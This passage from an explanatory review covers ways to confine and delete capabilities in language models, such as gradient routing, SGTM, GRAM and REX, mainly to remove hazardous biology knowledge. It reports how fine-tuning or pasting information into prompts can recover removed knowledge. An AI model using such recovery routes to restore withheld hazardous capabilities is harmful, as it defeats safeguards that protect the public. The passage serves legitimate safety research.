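| GPT-OSS-20B | MoEEdit | 96.9% | 38.8% | 80.9% | 78.0% | 469 s |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoTE | 94.6% | 37.6% | 81.9% | 72.4% | 89 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoEEdit | 93.4% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 717 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoTE | 89.2% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 113 s |

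MoTE was five to six times as fast as MoEEdit, not counting the time needed to compute the target values. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it left about 6.4 of 8 experts unchanged on prompts the edits did not target, compared with 7.4 for MoEEdit, and its specificity was about four points lower. Maksimov and colleagues suggest that restricting the edit to shared patterns causes the extra drift. For a pharmacy that corrects a few facts a month, saving six or seven minutes is hardly worth the loss, but a developer who applies thousands of edits to several models might choose MoTE for its speed.

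MoTE needed the projection. Without it, all three models scored about 50% on edited, paraphrased and neighbouring prompts, as if choosing between the old and new answers at random. Even with it, both editors reduced specificity more on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the most experts, than on the other two. MoEEdit lowered that model's specificity by about 8 points from 85.9% before editing, and MoTE lowered it by nearly 11.

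## Training a model so that a capability sits in removable parts

The router in an ordinary MoE model spreads each subject over many experts, so deleting one expert does not delete a subject. To make a subject removable, a developer can instead choose which weights will hold it by controlling which weights each text can change during training. The region is then a set of training texts, such as articles on virology, and the developer can later delete the weights tied to it.

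Most of this research aims to remove dangerous knowledge rather than correct wrong answers, but locality matters just as much because the deletion should leave everything else intact. The dangerous knowledge can also leak into weights that stay in the model.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight in a dense model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes according to what the example is about. Let a be a layer's output, and let m be a mask that is 1 for the units that should learn from the example and 0 for the rest. During training, the program replaces a with:

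m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function stop returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient from passing back through it. The sum always equals a, so the network's output does not change, but the example causes no weight updates through the masked units.

In an early test, a small network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. A decoder that received only the last 16 could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

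Language models were harder to divide. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to re-teach it virology from two examples. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on web text. The virology knowledge was therefore partly separate, but until the repair, deleting it also harmed the model's performance on other text.

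### Absorption

Labels are never complete, so a developer who simply leaves labelled virology articles out of the training data will leave some unlabelled ones in, and the model will learn from them. Gradient routing can still work on unlabelled text because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the designated units. Those units are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they already reduce the model's errors, so training is less likely to build the same features in the other weights.

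The team saw this when they routed only the word "California" to one number in a model's hidden states. The words most closely associated with that number later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They also trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. But the model also got worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

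Absorption depends on the designated units being active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own expert and only one expert runs at a time. DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories to the general expert, which learned from them, so deleting the forest expert did not remove the model's ability to predict such stories.

### SGTM's two rules

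*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It sets aside a small part of every layer for the target subject, typically one of 32 attention heads and 64 of several thousand MLP units. Text about the target subject can update only the weights in that part. The model processes other labelled text with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them.

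| Training text | Weights used to process it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only the designated weights |
| Labelled as something else | All except the designated weights | All except the designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero. SGTM computes the full gradient before discarding the unwanted part, so the designated weights receive the same gradient they would in ordinary training. The earlier method altered that gradient and did not stop the target text from updating some layers.

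Unlabelled text follows neither rule, so it shows how well absorption works. Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They defined leakage as:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two Spanish token counts, about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

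Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. These results are encouraging, but 64 million parameters is tiny, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine. Absorption was also incomplete. The designated weights changed much more in response to Spanish than to English, but the other weights changed almost equally in response to both.

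### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. A classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 10% means an ordinary model could have done equally well with 10% less training.

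| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because more text on general subjects took the place of the missing articles. SGTM removed the most biology, with a penalty of about 6% on general knowledge and 38% on related subjects. A pharmacy would notice the 38% penalty in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

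Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning the model on biology. They compared SGTM with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's hidden states on text it should forget. The RMU model returned to the ordinary model's level after 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model took 92 million, as many as the strictly filtered model, so deleting the designated weights was about as hard to undo as filtering out the biology data before training.

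The full model, before any deletion, could serve trusted users such as biologists. But strict masking made it learn biology inefficiently, with a penalty of 85%. Letting biology text update some of the other weights improved the full model considerably, and deletion still strongly reduced its biology capability.

### One module for each restricted subject

Some customers may need virology while others need cybersecurity. Training a separate model for every combination would be very expensive, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a model with several removable modules. Their method, GRAM, places small modules beside the main MLP in each layer. The layer's output is:

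output = E₁(u) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(u)

Here u is the hidden state, E₁ is the main MLP, and each other Eᵢ is the module for one restricted subject. The switch mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off. Labels determine which modules are on during training. After training, the developer sets the switches for each customer.

This gate depends on who is using the model, so unlike Anthropic's biology classifiers, it does not have to classify every request. A customer without access to the virology module gets a model that lacks most of what the module learned, no matter how they phrase a question.

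Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main MLP. Text on a restricted subject always updated its own module, and half of the time it also updated the shared weights. The researchers allowed this leakage deliberately because it helps the full model learn the subject.

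GRAM came close to matching a set of models trained on filtered data, with one training run instead of five. Its modules also worked together, so turning four of them on or off allows 16 combinations. LoRA adapters, an alternative that takes less compute, usually got worse when more than one was on.

The advantage over filtering was largest when half of the training text had no labels. After removal, the GRAM model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary model at 85%. A model can predict much of a virology paper from its general knowledge of English, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the removal was poor.

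The team tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models kept less of the removed subject, and filtered models followed the same trend. But the results at 2 billion parameters and above come from one run per size. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the instruction tuning that turns such a model into a chatbot.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in an already trained MoE model.

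The program first counts how often the router selects each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts. It then scales down the originals so that they compete less with their copies. In the biology test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scaled them down by half.

Next comes a round of training with masks like SGTM's. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can update only the original ones. The new experts are switched off for general text. Both kinds of text train the router, while attention and other shared weights stay frozen. An extra loss steers the router:

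λ₁ max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and λ₂ max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

Here z is the average share of routing weight that the new experts receive, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. These terms penalise the router if the new experts get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. Another term pushes the new experts' scores on general text below the cut-off for selection.

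In the biology test on Qwen3.5, the new experts were copies of the originals and stayed fixed during this training, so the separation came from weakening the originals, retraining them on general text and redirecting the router.

Finally, the program removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU, an unlearning method, to the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues measured the result on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

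| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Cleaned up, new experts in place | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Cleaned up, new experts removed | 32.4% | 77.2% |

After the cleanup, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. The whole procedure lowered MMLU by 5.2 points compared with the original model.

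It mattered which experts were removed. On another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score before cleanup from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

### Why REX needs a cleanup

Without the cleanup, Qwen3.5 kept about 65% of its above-chance score on WMDP-Bio after losing the new experts. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts, and some may have been in attention and other shared weights, which REX does not change during the transfer. But when the team put the new experts back into the cleaned model, it scored 80.8%. The model could therefore score high using the knowledge in either the new experts or the original weights, which suggests that REX copied much of the knowledge rather than moving it.

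The cleanup changes weights that stay in the model, so later fine-tuning can undo it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions filtered to remove life-science material.

| How the team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after |
|---|---|---|
| REX, with the new experts in place during fine-tuning and removed afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |
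| REX, with the new experts already removed | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |

RMU had the lowest score of the usable alternatives before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. REX's score rose by only 10.4 points when the new experts were present during fine-tuning, probably because the router sent related text to those experts, so removing them also removed what they had learned.

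An outsider who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the 63.0% result is the better guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it. That is almost the same as the model's score before the cleanup, 62.9%. Intern-S2 also returned to about its earlier score (64.6% after fine-tuning, 64.3% before the cleanup), but a third model, Gemma 4, recovered less. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have reversed the cleanup in two of the three models, but not the removal of the experts. Someone who deliberately trained the model on hazardous biology would probably recover more.

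### Experts trained separately

A developer can prevent this kind of leakage by never training the shared weights on the target text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model and trains one new expert beside it, along with that expert's row of the router. Ai2 then combines the experts and their rows into one MoE model.

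Only the expert and its row have learned from the organisation's data, so deleting both removes the data's influence. SGTM does not guarantee this, because unlabelled text can change any weight.

Shi and colleagues built a version with seven such experts and then removed the one for news. The model got worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The structure also kept the expert's weaknesses from spreading to the rest of the model. Alone, the news expert scored 36.4% on MMLU, compared with 55.9% for the public model, but the combined model scored 60.4%. Removing an expert can still change individual answers on other tasks, since the router has to send that expert's tokens to other experts.

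*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to chat models. Its method, BAR, added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a finished model with 7 billion parameters, but did not keep each capability strictly within its own expert. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use with the shared layers frozen, and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning for maths and code required changing all the shared weights. BAR averages the changes to shared weights across the experts and then trains a new router.

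The team also replaced the maths and code experts with better versions, one at a time, and measured the change in each category's score.

| Upgraded expert | Maths | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning | Chat | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +13.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Code | −0.4 | +16.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Scores in the other categories barely moved, which is a good result for a change of this size. But like an unchanged error rate, this does not show that the change had only local effects. BAR gave its best results with all five experts active for every token, so the new maths expert could influence an answer on any topic.

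Adding experts had a clearer side effect, lowering the chat score from 48.9 for the original model to 38.7 for the version with all four new experts. Morrison and colleagues correctly emphasise that later experts did not harm maths or code, but a company that extended its chatbot this way might find that customers liked it less.

### Regions without names or clear borders

SGTM, GRAM and FlexOlmo all need someone to name the region before training. This works for a subject like virology, which developers already know they may want to restrict, but not for a failure that appears after release, such as the pharmacy chatbot's trouble with children's doses. REX can start later, but it still needs texts that represent the region.

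*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a model without naming regions. Each document gets a limited pool of experts, and every token in the document has to use that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that handle related documents tend to form groups. A developer can later use a few example questions to find the group for a subject.

The team trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way. When they kept only the most relevant quarter of its experts, accuracy on a given subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for an ordinary MoE model. This shows that a group of experts can work without the others, but not that deleting the group would remove the model's knowledge of the subject, since the remaining experts and shared weights may also contain it.

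Dual-use knowledge has no clear boundary, and better labels would not change that. In REX, thorough removal took away ordinary biology along with the hazardous kind. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the accuracy lost in the biology tests. On Intern-S2, the model without the new experts scored 68.2% on these subjects, while a model that had only the cleanup scored 85.8%.

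A narrower region would preserve more of that knowledge but leave more for a determined user to exploit. Such a user can also paste the missing information into a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this.

These models are all far smaller than the leading companies' best. SGTM's largest had 254 million parameters and GRAM's had 5 billion. The REX test on Qwen3.5 used a model with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. A larger model may separate subjects more cleanly, as the trends in SGTM and GRAM suggest, but it may also be better at inferring the missing knowledge from what remains.
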